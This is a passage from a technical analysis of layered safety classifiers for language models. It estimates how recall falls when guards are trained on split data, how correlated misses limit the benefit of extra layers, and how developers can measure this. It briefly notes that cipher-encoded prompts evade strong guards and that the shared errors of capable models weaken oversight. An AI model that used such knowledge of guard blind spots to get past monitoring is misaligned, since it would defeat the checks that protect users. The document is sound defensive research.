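| 5,000 | 0.4–1.2 (measured) | 6–12 (measured) | 9–14 (measured) |
| 30,000 | 0–1 (extrapolated) | 2–6 (extrapolated) | 2–3 (extrapolated) |
| 90,000 | 0–1 (extrapolated) | 1–5 (extrapolated) | 1–3 (extrapolated) |
| 1 million | 0–1 (extrapolated) | 0–3 (extrapolated) | unknown |

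The F1 ranges for 1,000 and 5,000 examples come from Sreedhar and colleagues. The higher figures are from models trained for a fixed number of epochs, and the lower one is from models trained for equal numbers of steps. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to local language use, supports the lower end. It cut the training data from 16,000 examples to 1,000 (four halvings), and the false-positive rate stayed manageable.

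The recall ranges in those two rows come from MULI, the detector by Hu and colleagues, and from Jacob and colleagues' prompt-injection detector. The estimates for 30,000 and 90,000 examples also start from the prompt-injection detector's results. Halving its 20,000 training examples lowered recall by 6.0 points at 1% FPR and 3.4 points at 0.1% FPR, but the average loss per halving from 20,000 to 5,000 was 2.6 points at either limit. Under a power law, these losses shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples. The estimates use values of α from 0.13 to 0.35.

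Some classifiers will fall outside the table's estimates. Lu and colleagues' library of moderation cases lost much more F1, and so did the guard trained on Aegis 2.0 when it was tested on that dataset's own responses.

### Evidence from a million labels

The best evidence at the larger dataset sizes is about activation probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets and trained probes on 20 language models, using from 32 to as many as a million labels per dataset. Their policy-violation task is the closest to content moderation. Its examples come in pairs that show the same content with two different policy clauses. The content violates only one of the clauses, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing suspicious words in the content.

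Error here is one minus the AUC. For a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, error fell to 0.20 with 2,600 labels, 0.15 with 11,000 and 0.10 with 220,000. Between the last two sizes, each halving of the labels raised the error by about 10%, an exponent of 0.13. Undertraining is an unlikely explanation, because every probe of this type trained for at least 12,000 steps.

A rough conversion turns these errors into recall. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves with equal spread, then

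recall = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 1% FPR, an AUC of 0.90 gives 30% recall and an AUC of 0.85 gives 19%. Averaged over the 4.3 halvings between them, the loss is 2.5 points of recall per halving. The same assumption gives a loss of 1.1 points of F1 on a balanced test set.

Jacob and colleagues reported both AUC and recall, so their results can be used to test the conversion from one to the other. At 1% FPR, the conversion predicts 96% recall for 20,000 training examples, where they measured 95%. It predicts 86% for 10,000 examples, where they measured 89%, and 73% for 1,000, where they measured 62%. At 0.1% FPR it is off by as much as 18 points, so the table doesn't use it at that rate.

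For a single model, Wu and Wei's formula for the learning curve can be written as

E(n) = E_inf + (0.5 − E_inf) · h / (h + n)

Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and *h* is the number of labels at which a probe's error is halfway between 0.5 and its floor. For the 7-billion-parameter model on policy violations, *h* is about 870 and the floor is 0.093. With these values, the formula predicts that halving a million labels would raise the error by only 0.0004. But between 11,000 and 220,000 labels the measured error fell by 0.05, and the formula predicts a fall of only 0.028. The formula apparently reaches the floor too early, so its prediction of almost no loss is only the lower end of the estimate for a million examples. The upper end comes from TikTok's classifier for suggestive videos, which lost about 3 points of recall at 50% precision.

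Extrapolating from smaller datasets doesn't give a precise enough estimate either. When Wu and Wei fitted their formula to results with up to 100,000 labels, its typical error in predicting the result for a million labels was 0.019 for this type of probe, which is larger than the probable effect of one halving.

### Why the F1 column can mislead

Publicly available safety datasets may be too easy to show the full benefit of extra labels. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them with a classifier that used only words and word pairs, and its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With just 32 labels, their probe reached an AUC of 0.90 or more on half of these datasets. A guard's F1 can level off early on such data even if it still has much room to improve on harder cases.

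F1 is also a poor substitute for recall at a strict limit on false positives. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores on harmful requests of 88.8% for the guard of that name and 88.5% for a prompted DeepSeek model. When each threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. Two classifiers trained on different amounts of data would probably differ less than these two, but equal F1 scores don't guarantee equal recall. A developer who blocks flagged messages automatically should therefore use the recall columns for planning.

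### How far the correlation must fall

One way to define "cheap" is that two layers trained on separate halves together miss no more harmful content than two layers trained on all the data. Suppose each layer misses a share *m* of harmful items, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

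If two layers trained on all the data each miss 20% and ρ is 0.80, both miss 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.16, or 16.8%. If the split raises each miss rate to 22%, the correlation has to satisfy

0.0484 + ρ · 0.1716 = 0.168

which gives ρ ≈ 0.70. The split is worthwhile only if it lowers the correlation by more than 0.10.

| Recall each layer loses | Break-even ρ, starting from 0.80 | Break-even ρ, starting from 0.60 |
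|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 points | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 point | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 2 points | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 4 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 6 points | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 9 points | 0.41 | 0.25 |

For layers that start with a 20% miss rate, each point of lost recall requires the correlation ρ to fall by roughly 0.05. A loss of 6 points, as in MULI's results at 1% FPR, would require ρ to fall from 0.80 to 0.52.

At 0.1% FPR, MULI missed 58.6% of toxic prompts when trained on 4,000 prompts, already well above 20%, and 67.7% when trained on 2,000. If two such detectors were each trained on 4,000 prompts and their misses had a correlation of ρ = 0.80, 53.7% of toxic prompts would get past both. With 2,000 training prompts each, ρ would have to fall to 0.36 to keep that share the same.

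The two halves of a dataset may also produce layers of unequal quality. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general form for miss rates m₁ and m₂:

m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

When the miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1 even if one layer misses every item the other misses. The correlation is useful for planning, but a developer who has already trained both layers should compare the share of harmful items that both miss.

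### Holding total false positives fixed

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms, which also increase as the layers' mistakes become less correlated. If either layer can block a message, both have the same small FPR *f*, and their false alarms have correlation *r*, the total FPR is about f(2 − r).

With *r* = 0.80 and a total limit of 1%, each layer can have an FPR of 0.83%. If the split lowers *r* to 0.70, each layer must stay below 0.77%. This stricter threshold lowers recall, in addition to the loss from having less data. MULI's recall rises by about 12 points per doubling of the FPR between 0.1% and 1%, and by about 5 points per doubling between 1% and 10%.

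If the correlation between false alarms falls along with the correlation between misses, the break-even point has to account for both. In the example with a 2-point loss, ρ would have to fall from 0.80 to between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which of MULI's two slopes applies. A developer who compares only the harmful items that both layers miss could therefore approve a split that makes the system worse at its actual false-positive limit.

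Measuring each layer separately is not enough to predict how many harmless requests the whole system will wrongly refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from such measurements that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of them, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### What correlation to expect

No published experiment appears to measure ρ for two guards trained on separate halves of one dataset, so the starting value of 0.80 is an assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed report loosely comparable figures. The most similar pair among their seven safeguards had a correlation of about 0.65, but two repetitions of the same test with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. These correlations compare which types of harmful request got through, and the wording of the requests could differ between safeguards, so they don't directly estimate ρ for two classifiers reading the same prompt.

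Part of the correlation comes from inputs that are hard for almost any guard. Wu and colleagues found that when prompts were encoded, for example with a Caesar cipher, two strong guards had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% on the chatbot's final responses. Suppose both layers always miss the same tenth of harmful items, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest. Each layer then misses 20%, and ρ is 0.44 even though their other misses are unrelated. Splitting the data couldn't lower the correlation further unless it helped one of the layers with the hard items.

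Studies of general language models also suggest that a shared base model limits the benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. Two guards fine-tuned from one base model would share a developer and architecture however their labels were divided. It is uncertain how much of this applies to yes-or-no safety decisions.

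### How a developer can measure the loss

A developer can replace most of these assumptions with measurements:

1. **Group related examples before splitting.** Keep all the wordings, translations and responses that belong to one prompt together. Hu and colleagues did this for LMSYS-Chat-1M by grouping similar prompts and never dividing a group between training and test data.

2. **Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data.** Use at least four random subsets at each of the smaller sizes, with the same share of harmful examples. For the half-size runs, train on both sides of each split, because those pairs also provide the correlation. Repeat the full-size run with several random seeds.

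3. **Tune the training at each size.** Choose the learning rate separately and stop when the validation score stops improving, to avoid undertraining on the smaller sets.

4. **Set each threshold at the deployed false-positive limit.** Use a large sample of the harmless traffic the system will see, and include similar traffic in training. In an early version of Karne's experiment, the harmless training prompts came from OpenAssistant but the thresholds came from WildChat. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and one fine-tuned guard did worse than the original.

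5. **Check the apparent errors.** Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged 66.6% to be genuine mistakes by the model. Wrong test labels can look like shared misses. If 5% of the items labeled harmful are actually harmless and both layers correctly pass them, two otherwise independent layers with 20% miss rates will appear to have a correlation of 0.17. The reviewers shouldn't see the guard's verdict. Liu and colleagues showed annotators the guard's predictions and explanations, which may have influenced the corrected labels.

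6. **Measure pairs as well as single classifiers.** Record recall overall and by category of harm, the share of harmful items that both layers miss, and the total FPR when either can block. Compare each pair trained on halves with a pair trained on all the data from different random seeds, after setting both pairs to the same total FPR.

7. **Fit the learning curve with and without a floor.** Report both fits, with intervals from resampling the training runs and the groups of test items. If the fits disagree about the last halving, use the measured difference.

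For a guard that writes out its reasoning, scores should be averages over repeated runs. Sreedhar and colleagues used four runs per item.

### How many test items this takes

To detect a fall in recall, a developer should test both classifiers on the same harmful items. Only the items that exactly one of them misses provide information about the difference. If those items make up a share *d* of the test set and the fall in recall is δ, the number of harmful items needed is about

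7.85 · d / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a conventional 5% significance test. For a fall from 80% to 78%, with a correlation of 0.8 between the misses of the full-data and half-data classifiers, *d* is 6.7% and the test needs about 1,300 harmful items.

| Fall in recall from 80% | Same items, correlation 0.8 | Same items, correlation 0.6 | Different items for each classifier |
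|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 5,100 | 10,200 | 25,600 per classifier |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 2,600 | 6,500 per classifier |
| 4 points | 340 | 680 | 1,700 per classifier |
| 6 points | 160 | 310 | 770 per classifier |

Most public test sets are too small to reliably detect a 2-point fall. Zhao and colleagues list 754 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's test set, 522 in OpenAI's moderation benchmark, 362 in ToxicChat and 232 in an Aegis test set. At a correlation of 0.8, a developer using ToxicChat can reliably detect a fall of at least about 4 points. For a category with 100 harmful test items, the fall must be at least about 8 points, so the developer may have to pool related categories or write more test cases for the rare ones.

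These counts apply to two particular trained classifiers with fixed thresholds. They don't account for variation between training runs, which is why the procedure calls for several subsets, or for uncertainty in the thresholds.

Reducing the threshold error takes far more harmless messages than harmful ones. With 100 permitted false alarms, a threshold's true FPR is typically off by about 10%, which changes recall by 1.7 points at MULI's steeper slope. With 1,000 permitted false alarms, the error in recall falls to about half a point. Reaching 1,000 requires 100,000 harmless messages at a 1% FPR limit and a million at 0.1%.

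Ordinary traffic can supply most of these messages, but the developer has to review some of them. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a million unfiltered messages contain about 1,000 harmful ones, as many as the false alarms that a 0.1% limit allows. Treating the whole million as harmless would therefore push the threshold much too high. To set it correctly, the developer only needs to review messages from the highest score down until 1,000 prove harmless, which would take at most about 2,000 labels per classifier.
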